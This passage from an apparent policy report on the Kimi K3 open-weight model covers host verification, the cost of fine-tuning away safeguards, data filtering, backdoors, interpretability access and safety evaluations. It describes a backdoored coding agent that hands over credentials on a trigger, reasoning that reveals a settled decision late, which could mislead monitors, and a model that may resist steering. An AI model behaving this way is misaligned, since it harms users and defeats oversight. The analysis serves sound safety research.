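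### Proof from the host

In some methods, the host supplies evidence along with the answer. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) proposes using a cryptographic commitment. The host records some of the model's internal activity at each token as the model writes, then sends the customer a short code calculated from the whole record. If anyone changed the record later, the code would no longer match. After the host sends the code, a checker chooses some tokens at random, asks for their records, and compares them with measurements taken earlier from the genuine model.

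The order matters because the host must commit itself before it knows what the checker will inspect. In Liu's experiments, the method caught all 17 simulated cheating attempts and added at most 2.1% to processing time when the host handled 32 requests together. A host could still run the genuine model just to produce the record and send the customer a cheaper model's answer. But running the genuine model for the record took about 97% as long as serving it honestly, so the host would gain little.

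The largest model in these experiments had nine billion parameters. Somebody would have to run K3 to take the reference measurements, and would need a special program to interpret its internal activity. Customers who couldn't do this themselves would have to trust whoever did. A full cryptographic proof that the host ran the correct calculation would remove much of the need for trust, but Liu estimates that producing one takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as running the model normally.

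Another proposal relies on a trusted auditor. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a small addition to each model that makes it favour certain words when it summarises its reasoning. Only the auditor knows which words, so only the auditor can check a summary for them. The customer has to trust the auditor to keep the list secret and to judge fairly. The check covers only the summary, so a host that produces summaries and answers separately could pass it while using another model for the answers.

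Trusted hardware offers the strongest protection against a host that is determined to cheat. Some recent NVIDIA GPUs can run a model in a protected area and issue a signed statement of which software and weights are loaded there. The customer compares that statement with a known fingerprint of the published files. Cai and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model this way on one H100. The protection reduced total output by 15% with a single request and by 3% with 64 at once. K3 needs many GPUs that constantly exchange data, so the reduction could be different.

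The host has to offer this service, and its software has to be open enough for outsiders to know what the signed statement covers. The customer then no longer has to trust the host about which model is running, but does have to trust the chip maker. For K3, the host and the chip maker can be the same company, since NVIDIA makes the chips and also hosts the model.

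## Can users change the model, and does its size protect its safeguards?

A customer who audits a host wants K3 exactly as Moonshot published it. Other users want to modify it, and what they can change depends on whether they have the weights.

Customers can change their prompts and whatever settings the host allows. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning. The customer supplies examples or a way of scoring answers, and the host trains a modified version of the model on its own machines and serves it to that customer. Fireworks sells this kind of service for Kimi K2.5, according to a Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) quotes. The host can inspect the training data and refuse the job, but these checks can fail. Tse and colleagues note that customers have used fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of closed models too.

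A self-hoster can change everything, including the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the records. Some developers release a filter program with their weights, but a self-hoster can leave it off.

### Why fine-tuning takes more memory

To run a model, a computer needs enough memory for the weights and some working space. To fine-tune it, the computer also has to work out how to adjust each weight. It runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. These values are called gradients. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and moves on to the next examples.

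The program usually keeps several numbers for each weight. Adam, a widely used method for setting the size of each adjustment, uses two running averages, one of the weight's recent gradients and one of their squares. The program also needs a precise copy of the weights, because most adjustments are too small to move a 4-bit weight from one of its 16 values to the next.

For a model with a trillion parameters, a common arrangement needs this much memory:

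| What the program stores | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights (16 bits) | 2 | 2 TB |
| Gradients (16 bits) | 2 | 2 TB |
| Precise copy of the weights (32 bits) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Two running averages (32 bits each) | 8 | 8 TB |
| All of these | 16 | 16 TB |

Full fine-tuning needs about 32 times as much memory as running the same model at 4 bits, which takes 0.5 TB. Fine-tuning would fill the memory of 200 H100s, not counting intermediate results. Engineers can reduce the total by storing some of the numbers less precisely.

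They can save far more by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. The best-known way of doing this is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model stores many of its weights in large grids, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*:

new weights = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, it contains 51.4 million weights. *B* might have 7,168 rows and 16 columns, and *A* 16 rows and 7,168 columns. Together they contain about 229,000 weights, or 0.45% as many as *W*. Only these weights need gradients and running averages.

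If the added weights amount to 1% of a trillion-parameter model, there are 10 billion of them, and they take up 160 GB at 16 bytes each. The frozen weights take up 500 GB at 4 bits each, so the total is 660 GB, which fits on a single server with eight H200s. The same calculation for K3 gives about 2,010 GB, which a server with eight B300s could hold with less than 300 GB left for intermediate results.

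The smaller job could run on 16 H100s, which would cost $768 a day at Hyperstack's spot price of $2 per GPU-hour. Full fine-tuning on 256 H100s would cost about $12,300 a day. The total cost depends on how long the training takes, and preparing good examples can cost more than the computing. Added weights generally work better for changing a model's manner or format than for teaching it a large body of new knowledge.

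### Two companies that retrained very large models

Perplexity made R1 1776 by retraining the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 with NVIDIA's NeMo 2.0 software to remove its political restrictions. To find training prompts, experts identified sensitive topics, and Perplexity built a system that recognised questions about them in several languages. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, Perplexity found it hard to get accurate, well-reasoned answers to these prompts and did not disclose its exact sources.

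eWeek gives an example of the result. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect NVIDIA's share price, the original R1 avoided the financial question and repeated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 discussed possible Chinese retaliation, such as tariffs and export bans.

Perplexity tested its version on more than 1,000 examples, using human reviewers and other language models as judges. It claims in its own model card, *R1 1776*, that the model kept its reasoning ability. Naseh and colleagues independently found that the restrictions were gone. Perplexity needed only 40,000 prompts to remove them from a model of this size, and it then published the new weights for anyone to use.

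Cursor, which makes a programming tool, changed much more when it built its coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the work. Cursor first continued K2.5's original training on a large collection of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times and the training program adjusts the weights to favour the more successful attempts. At this stage, Cursor adjusted all the weights rather than a small added set.

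The training ran on NVIDIA B300s and used GPUs in three regions of the world. Cursor wrote its own low-level software for them, while Fireworks ran the copies of the model that attempted the tasks. The model also needed somewhere safe to run its code. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes a platform that can run hundreds of thousands of isolated programming environments. Very few organisations could repeat the project, but Cursor did not have to develop its own trillion-parameter model.

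Cursor ran both models on three coding tests:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor created from its own engineers' work and closely resembles the training tasks. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual may be much smaller than it looks, because Moonshot reported 73.0% for K2.5 using its own set-up. Cursor's tests mostly measure coding and how well the model works with programmers, so they don't show whether the model still refuses the requests that K2.5 refused before the training.

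Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but did not mention Kimi in its launch post, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. After users identified the model, Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had used it under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor later trained Composer 2.5 from the same weights, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains.

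### When a refusal blocks a defender

Hugging Face wanted fewer refusals for a different reason, because Claude's safeguards had blocked the company's analysis of the July 2026 attack. It switched to open-weight models, but CBS News doesn't name them or say whether anyone had altered them. The case is therefore better evidence for having access to open-weight models than for removing their safeguards.

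More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a similar argument in a letter that month. They said defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed that open-weight models make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have a commercial interest, since NVIDIA sells the chips that self-hosters need and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

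### The case that size protects safeguards

Criminals have the same freedom that helped Hugging Face, provided they can run the model. Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They divide potential misusers into four tiers. The last column applies the memory figures above to K3.

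| Tier | What people in it can do | What K3's size means for them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Use existing software and published tricks for getting round refusals, without changing the weights | They can use K3 through a host, or run a heavily compressed copy slowly on expensive home equipment |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune on a single server with public tools | Training added weights just fits on eight B300s |
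| Professional teams | Retrain all the weights and build agents around the model | They need about 20 servers of that kind |
| Well-resourced actors | Match a developer's money, data and expertise | Size is only a modest obstacle |

If a model runs on a laptop, people in the second tier can remove its safeguards at home, and people in the first tier can use the result. Most of them can do neither with K3. Anyone offering an altered K3 to the public also needs a data centre, whose owner may refuse to host it and is easy for the police to find.

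Very few people own twenty B300 servers, as this argument says, but people who want to alter a model can rent the hardware for a few days. At the prices above, a trillion-parameter model costs hundreds of dollars a day to train with added weights and thousands to retrain fully. A criminal group could afford either. The rental company knows who is paying, which may deter some people, but it has no particular reason to examine what its customers are training.

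Only one person or group has to remove a model's safeguards, because they can publish the result for others. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can do this for ordinary users. With LoRA, the team needs to share only the added weights. If these amount to 1% of K3's parameters, they take up 56 GB at 16 bits each, and anyone who already has K3 can apply them. According to CBS News, Hugging Face already lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for those whose refusals have been removed, though most people who download them couldn't run one the size of K3.

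The recipient still needs a machine that can run the model, and the model's size protects against some uses better than others. An agent that breaks into computer systems may need millions of tokens, and the home K3 machine described earlier would take days or weeks to process them. But that machine could write a few pages of dangerous instructions in minutes.

Larger models can also do more harm once their safeguards are gone. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. In tests of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap in biochemical and cyber capabilities grew with model size.

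Suppose a small model can answer 20% of a set of dangerous questions and a large one can answer 70%, but safeguards make both refuse all of them. The models look equally safe until someone removes the safeguards, and then each answers every question it can. The large model's bigger increase in answers shows that its safeguards were blocking more, not that they were easier to remove.

Fewer people can remove a larger model's safeguards, but each of them gains more by doing so. Which effect matters more depends on the kind of harm. Size helps a great deal when many people would each do a little damage, because it keeps most of them out. It offers little protection against a few capable groups that could do severe damage, since they are the most likely to have the money needed. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should consider the expected safety gap when they decide how large a model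 to build.

### How long trained-in safeguards last

The cost of altering K3 depends on both the size of the machine and the amount of training required. A safeguard is durable if removing it takes a lot of work. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the job slow and expensive.

Current safeguards are not very durable. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. Other researchers have tried "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. It tends to hide the knowledge instead, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back. Developers have also tried to build in safeguards that would take almost as much work to remove as retraining the model, but have so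 far struggled to make them reliable. Some tests also make a safeguard look stronger than it is, which can make reviewers too optimistic.

K3's size makes each training step expensive by a hobbyist's standards, but if a few steps are enough to break a safeguard, a short run on rented GPUs could still be affordable.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company that trained K3 on its accounting records could lose some of Moonshot's safeguards, so after any fine-tuning it should test whether the model still refuses harmful requests, as well as how well it does the accounting.

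### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that has been suppressed in a model. Some developers therefore filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The best-known study of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text that could help someone make biological weapons.

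The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

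Filtering the training data is a much stronger protection than a trained-in refusal, but a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. This matters for K3, which people often run as an agent with access to outside sources. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abusive text.

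Cybersecurity may be especially hard to filter out of training data because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Consistent with this, when Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training, the model's score on hard cybersecurity problems fell only modestly.

Filtering has not always worked, either. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, and suggest that the details of the method may matter a great deal. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again, which would be extremely expensive for a model of K3's size.

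The evidence that outsiders can change very large models is stronger than the evidence that developers can protect them. Perplexity removed restrictions from a model with 671 billion parameters, and Cursor retrained every weight of one with more than a trillion. *Deep Ignorance* tested its protections on models about 1/400 the size of K3. Developers could also train selected abilities into separate parts of a model and withhold those parts, but researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale. The largest model in the Safety Gap Toolkit had about a seventh of K3's parameters, so the trend it found may not extend to K3's size, especially as K3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token.

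### What a self-hoster has to take on

Most organisations that run K3 themselves don't want to remove its safeguards, but they still have to replace the protection that a host would provide. Microsoft and NVIDIA set out what this involves in a joint paper in October 2026, which Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises. The paper sorts the risks into five categories, such as cybersecurity and data protection, and 30 more specific types. Its guidance is voluntary.

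The first advice in the guidance is to "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking where a file came from before testing what the model does. The usual tool is a cryptographic signature. The publisher's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The user's computer recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature using the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed even one weight, the fingerprints won't match. If a model has no signature, the guidance is for organisations to record its integrity as an open risk.

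Testing alone can't replace this check because a model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input. A tester who doesn't know that input is unlikely to find the backdoor. The security company ProjectDiscovery put one into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the model worked as a coding agent and encountered the trigger, it handed over the project's credentials. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing only about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

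Developers have often distributed weights in a format called Pickle, which can run a program on the user's computer as soon as the file is opened, before the model starts. Attackers have used such files to deliver malware. Hubs scan files for malware, but researchers at the security company F5 Labs warn that a scan does not guarantee that a file is safe.

A signature shows that a file is the one Moonshot published, but not that Moonshot trained the model honestly or well. It also covers only that exact file, and home users of K3 usually need a smaller, quantized copy, which has a different fingerprint. They have to trust whoever compressed it or get the full 1.56 TB and compress it themselves.

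Self-hosters also need their own filters. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking both prompts and answers, restricting who can use the model, limiting how many requests each person can make, and having people review important decisions. An organisation can update these controls in a day, but retraining the model and replacing every copy takes much longer. Filters help against careless employees and against outsiders who reach the model through the organisation's website, but they can't stop a self-hoster who wants to misuse it.

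Nobody can update a self-hosted copy remotely, so once the model is running, the organisation has to keep watching for newly reported weaknesses, new ways of misusing the model, and changes to the page it was downloaded from. Attackers read the same reports, which is why the guidance urges organisations to respond quickly. A bank with a security department can probably manage this, but a university lab that has borrowed a server to run K3 may have nobody assigned to it.

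On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, developed with Microsoft and other companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, the free package includes tests based on NVIDIA and Microsoft's list of risks, and further training to correct the weaknesses the tests reveal. To use that training on K3, a self-hoster still needs enough hardware to fine-tune the model.

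## What can independent researchers test, and what does size put out of their reach?

NVIDIA's package gives self-hosters ready-made tests, but independent researchers, such as university scientists with no stake in K3, often want to investigate their own questions. Moonshot lets them download the weights, but *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from access, which also requires the resources to use what a developer publishes. Researchers can learn more about K3 if they can examine more of its internal workings.

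### Four levels of access

Outside auditors of closed models have usually had only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more. With white-box access, auditors can also read the weights, fine-tune the model and see its activations, the intermediate numbers each layer calculates as it processes text. Many partial levels of access exist between the two.

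| Access | What a researcher can find out | What stays hidden | Who has it for K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | How often a service refuses or makes mistakes on chosen prompts | Whether the model or a filter caused a refusal | Any customer |
| Token probabilities | How close the model came to a different answer | What led the model to its answer | Self-hosters, and customers if their host reports them |
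| Activations | What information the model holds at each step, and whether it uses it | What further training could bring out | Self-hosters |
| Retraining | Whether hidden abilities return, and how long safeguards last | What the original training data contained | Self-hosters with extra hardware |

A tester who sees only text can try a tiny share of all possible prompts, so they tend to find the failures they thought to look for. Token probabilities also show how close a model is to giving a different answer. Suppose two models both refuse a request, but one gives the refusal a probability of 99.9% and the other 60%. At a temperature of 0, their answers look equally safe. A tester who sees the probabilities can tell that the second model is closer to complying, and can adjust the prompt gradually to find which changes make it comply.

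A tester who has the weights can calculate gradients, which show how changes to a prompt would affect the chance of a harmful answer. This makes the search for weaknesses much more efficient. The tester can also fine-tune the model, which can reveal abilities it has but normally doesn't show.

Google took the opposite view in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper, Ezell and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. But black-box tests have an advantage over white-box tests because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, they show how a system behaves in practice. A researcher who studied only the weights of Kimi K2.6 would not have found the filter that Spörer ran into on Moonshot's API.

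Researchers with full access to the weights still lack what Casper, Ezell and colleagues call "outside-the-box" information, such as the training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Without the training data, researchers can't easily tell whether K3 solved an exam question or reproduced an answer from that data.

### What a fixed copy adds

Researchers who hold a copy of the weights can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, because the developer cannot alter that copy or cut off their access to it. They also need to record the numerical precision, software and sampling settings, since each can change the model's answers.

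Researchers who use someone else's copy lose much of this benefit, because the host can replace the model. The Czech computing centre CERIT-SC (2026) replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro on its service and kept "kimi-k3" as one of the new model's names. It announced the change in its public log, but a scientist who missed the notice could have run half an experiment on each model and reported all of it as K3. Anyone with the original files can repeat the work on K3.

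A fixed copy also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. On its own cybersecurity test, Moonshot reported one score for K3.1 Pro and a higher one for an unrestricted version. If Moonshot shared the test problems, anyone able to run K3.1 Pro could check the lower score, but they would need the unrestricted version to check the higher one.

When results disagree, open weights make it easier to find out why. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports 38.5% accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems for a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. DeepSeek's published figure is about 85%. The paper's experiment handled the model's answers in an unusual way, so the gap doesn't show that DeepSeek was wrong. Other researchers can download the same weights and test each difference in method in turn.

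To repeat a study, researchers also need to know what equipment it used. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers from leading conferences on language technology. Only 38.5% stated both the type and the number of GPUs.

### Inside DeepSeek and Kimi

A few teams have studied the activations of very large open-weight models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) investigated the effect of meaningless filler on DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, which has a trillion. Both models answer some questions better when a row of dots or numbers separates the question from the answer. On small systems of equations, this filler raised V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and K2's from 18% to 36%, although neither model wrote out any reasoning.

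The researchers ran their own 4-bit copies of the models to see what was happening at the dots. For K2, this takes a machine like a server with eight H200s. They used the logit lens, which puts an earlier layer's activations through the model's last step, as if that layer were the final one. This produces a list of the tokens those activations most resemble.

In one set of questions, the model had to add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). The first number typically appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers usually appeared but the total did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

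To check whether V3 used this information, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that differed in one fact and copied only the stored results for the dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate tokens, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. This test matters because finding information in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns.

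The researchers recovered the hidden steps 82–94% of the time, using another language model to help interpret the lists. A tester with only text access would have seen that the dots helped but not what the model was doing. All the tasks had clear intermediate steps, so the method may work less well on open-ended reasoning.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether DeepSeek R1's written reasoning shows when the model has settled on an answer. They trained probes, which are small programs, to predict R1's final choice on multiple-choice questions from its activations, and compared them with a second language model that read only R1's text.

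On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 cases, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish. In one of these, R1 wrote that it needed to recall a historical term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the text reader improved together, which suggests that R1 needed the written reasoning. A safety team that monitors a model only by reading its reasoning could therefore miss an early decision, particularly on easy questions.

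*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes how Goodfire, a company that develops tools for looking inside models, tried to change R1's behaviour through its activations. Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders, which are extra models that break R1's activations down into "features". Many features correspond to a recognisable idea or habit, such as going back to correct a mistake. Researchers can strengthen a feature and see how the answer changes, which they call steering.

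Steering R1 worked only after the model had begun its reasoning with a phrase such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". Strengthening some features too much made R1 first return to its original behaviour and then become incoherent. Goodfire, which had not yet studied this effect systematically, suspects that R1 detects when its reasoning is confused and corrects it. If so, the model may also counteract steering meant to suppress dishonest answers.

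### The cost of one study

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published in February 2026, describes a larger project in enough detail to estimate its cost. The company recorded activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model, for three billion tokens of text, then trained a sparse autoencoder on those activations. The recordings took up 33 TB after compression.

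A server with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so the recording required:

3,000,000,000 ÷ 14,000 ≈ 214,000 seconds ≈ 60 hours on one server, or about 480 GPU-hours

Goodfire finished recording the activations in six hours by using ten servers. It doesn't name the GPUs, but the recording would cost about $960 at Hyperstack's spot price of $2 per GPU-hour, or $2,400 at $5. Other costs would include training the autoencoder, storing the data, failed attempts, and the salaries of the engineers who adapted SGLang to save activations without slowing down too much.

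K3 has just over three times as many active parameters, so the same recording would take roughly 1,560 GPU-hours and cost about $3,100 at $2 per GPU-hour. Storage could be a bigger problem. One layer of K3 produces 7,168 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, three billion tokens would take up about 43 TB for that layer and 4,000 TB for all 93 layers.

These sums are modest for a funded research project. The difficulty for universities is getting enough GPUs at the same time. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could use up to 16. Four GPUs provide 480 GPU-hours in five days, so the typical respondent had enough computing time for Goodfire's recording but nowhere near enough memory:

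| Equipment | Total memory | Trillion-parameter model at 4 bits (500 GB) | K3 (1,561 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical respondent, with four 80 GB A100s | 320 GB | Too small | Too small |
| Best-equipped respondents, with sixteen A100s | 1,280 GB | Fits, if the servers are linked | Too small |
| Hyperstack's set-up for K3, with 32 H100s | 2,560 GB | Fits | Fits |

The table overstates what many respondents could run, because their GPUs had only 24 or 48 GB of memory. Also, 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't run one job across several servers.

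Renting GPUs would solve the memory problem, but 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Universities generally prefer to buy hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Buying makes sense for a machine in constant use, but this preference leaves a researcher who needs 32 GPUs for one weekend with no way to pay for them.

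The survey was small and recruited people through social media and personal contacts. It is also more than two years old, so some universities will have better equipment by now. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still cited what appear to be the survey's figures in November 2026.

### What researchers give up

Most researchers can use K3 through a host, but they get only text and perhaps some token probabilities. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, note that commercial services don't provide activations or gradients. Researchers who need these usually choose a smaller model. The team reviewed 184 papers about the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a common multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, even though much better open-weight models were available by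 then.

Researchers who do study a large model may have to run fewer trials. To find out which sentence in a model's reasoning mattered, they can restart the reasoning from each sentence many times and compare the endings. Boppana and colleagues say doing this thoroughly can be too expensive for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. With 100 questions, 100 sentences per question, 100 restarts per sentence and 1,000 tokens per restart, K3 would generate a billion tokens, at a cost of $15,000 at Moonshot's price. A researcher with $1,500 could make only ten restarts per sentence, and the results would be much less certain.

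Retraining is harder still. Suppose a team wants to know how much harmful data it takes to undo a model's refusals. It might try five amounts of data and repeat each three times, because training results vary by chance. For a trillion-parameter model, training only a small set of added weights would cost about $11,500 if each of the 15 runs took a day on 16 H100s. Retraining all the weights would cost about $184,000 if each run took a day on 256 H100s. A team that can afford only one run won't learn how reliably its method works.

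### Can a smaller model stand in?

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports that 76% of the 312 language researchers surveyed thought it would help if developers released smaller versions alongside large models. DeepSeek's "distilled" models, which were trained on R1's output and have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, serve this purpose. Many researchers use them to study how R1 reasons. For example, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) aims to explain R1 but analyses distilled versions with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) also uses distilled models, and finds that small changes to the activations during reasoning can reverse the final answer.

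Findings like these may well hold for R1, but researchers have to check them on R1 itself. Boppana and colleagues ran the same general-knowledge test on R1 and on distilled versions with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In R1, the probes could predict the answer accurately almost from the start. In the 7-, 14- and 32-billion versions, they improved mainly towards the end, and in the smallest version they started little better than chance. The smaller models probably had fewer of the answers stored and had to work them out. A researcher who studied only the distilled versions would have overestimated how well R1's written reasoning reflects the way it reaches its answers.

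Naseh and colleagues' tests showed that R1's political restrictions barely carried over to the distilled models. Models of similar size can also behave differently. Brauer and colleagues found that filler helped both V3 and K2 with addition, but not a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters. Small models are still useful for developing a method cheaply, as long as researchers then test the main result on the large model. That test may need only a few days of rented hardware.

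### Sharing one large copy

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets many researchers study the internals of the same running model. It is a free service from Northeastern University, and NDIF's *The Fabric* lists a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois as its partner. Researchers write a short program on their own computer specifying which activations to read or change. The software, NNsight, sends the program to the server as a list of operations. The server carries them out while the model runs and returns only the results the researcher asked to keep. In one example, setting three values inside a small Llama model high made it complete a sentence about truth with the opposite meaning.

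Sharing one copy of a model saves money because researchers don't each have to load their own. It also avoids moving large amounts of data. All 93 layers of K3 would produce about 1.3 MB of activations per token, or 1.3 GB for a 1,000-token answer, but a researcher might need only a few numbers from them.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed the system to spread very large models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, across several servers. At 16 bits, that model takes up 810 GB, about half as much as K3, so the design could plausibly handle K3 if the Fabric had enough free GPUs. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the Fabric draws on a newer cluster called DeltaAI and on the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing. *eDIF* (2025) describes the Fabric's European counterpart, which runs on NVIDIA A6000 GPUs with 48 GB each. K3 would need 33 of them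 for its weights alone.

Even a shared facility with enough hardware limits what researchers can do. Its operator decides which models to load and when to replace them, as CERIT-SC did with K3. Researchers who want to retrain all of a model's weights need their own copy, because other people are using the shared one.

Public research clouds can provide separate copies. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents expected Swiss universities to share 10,000 H100s soon, enough for more than 300 copies of K3. Access is less even in the United States. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. A small college is less likely to have staff who know how to apply for computing time or run a model across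 several servers.

Commercial hosts already run the models and could also offer access to activations. Goodfire showed that a program many hosts use can record activations at a useful speed. But a host would have to run researchers' code on machines that process other customers' prompts, or set aside a whole server for the researchers. A dedicated server would cost about as much as renting the hardware directly.

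### Testing without anyone's permission

Studying K3's internals without help from Moonshot or a host requires the same hardware as hosting it, and people who can adapt the software. Goodfire has shown it can do this kind of work. Rival AI developers, large cloud companies, and universities with access to a big national cluster could also do it.

Some of these groups are independent of Moonshot but have interests of their own. Goodfire sells its expertise in interpreting models, and most of the team behind *Reasoning Theater* works there. Samuel Marks, one of the three researchers who studied the dots, works at Anthropic, which competes with both DeepSeek and Moonshot. Both teams published their code, so others can check the results if they can run the models.

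An ordinary university group can briefly join them by renting GPUs. The rental company doesn't need to know which model the group is testing, and K3's licence allows the research. Renting Hyperstack's 32 H100s for a week would cost about $10,750 at the spot price. A project with a grant could pay that, but it is a lot for a PhD student with no cloud budget, and about 60% of the people in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey were PhD students.

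## What have outside safety evaluations found, and which version did they test?

Several government institutes and security companies, which can afford hardware that most university groups can't, have tested K3 or similar models for dangerous abilities. Readers need to know what they tested to interpret the results, because the name "Kimi K3" can refer to three quite different things.

An evaluator can test a hosted service, which combines the model with one host's settings and filters. An evaluator with enough hardware can instead download the published weights and run them without filters. The most demanding option is to build a worst-case version, the most dangerous model someone could make from those weights. This involves removing the model's refusals and training it further in a risky subject, such as biology.

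### Which results carry over

If a hosted service helps a tester with a dangerous task, a self-hoster with the same weights can expect at least as much help, because neither the host's filters nor the model's trained refusals prevented it. The tester learns much less from a refusal. It may come from a filter that self-hosters don't have, and fine-tuning may remove even a refusal trained into the weights.

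| Version tested | If it performs a dangerous task | If it refuses or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The published weights can probably do it too | A self-hoster may still succeed, because the host's filters or settings may be responsible |
| Published weights | Altered versions can do it too, and so can services without a suitable filter | An altered version may still do it |
| Worst-case version | Someone with similar skill and money could build a model that does it | The published weights and the services that use them probably can't do it either |

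An alarming result for one version therefore also applies to less protected versions, while a reassuring result also applies to better-protected ones. Only a worst-case test can offer reassurance about what anyone with the weights could do, and only if the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would. These inferences are only probable, because a host may run a modified copy of the model or give it tools that other users lack.

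### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

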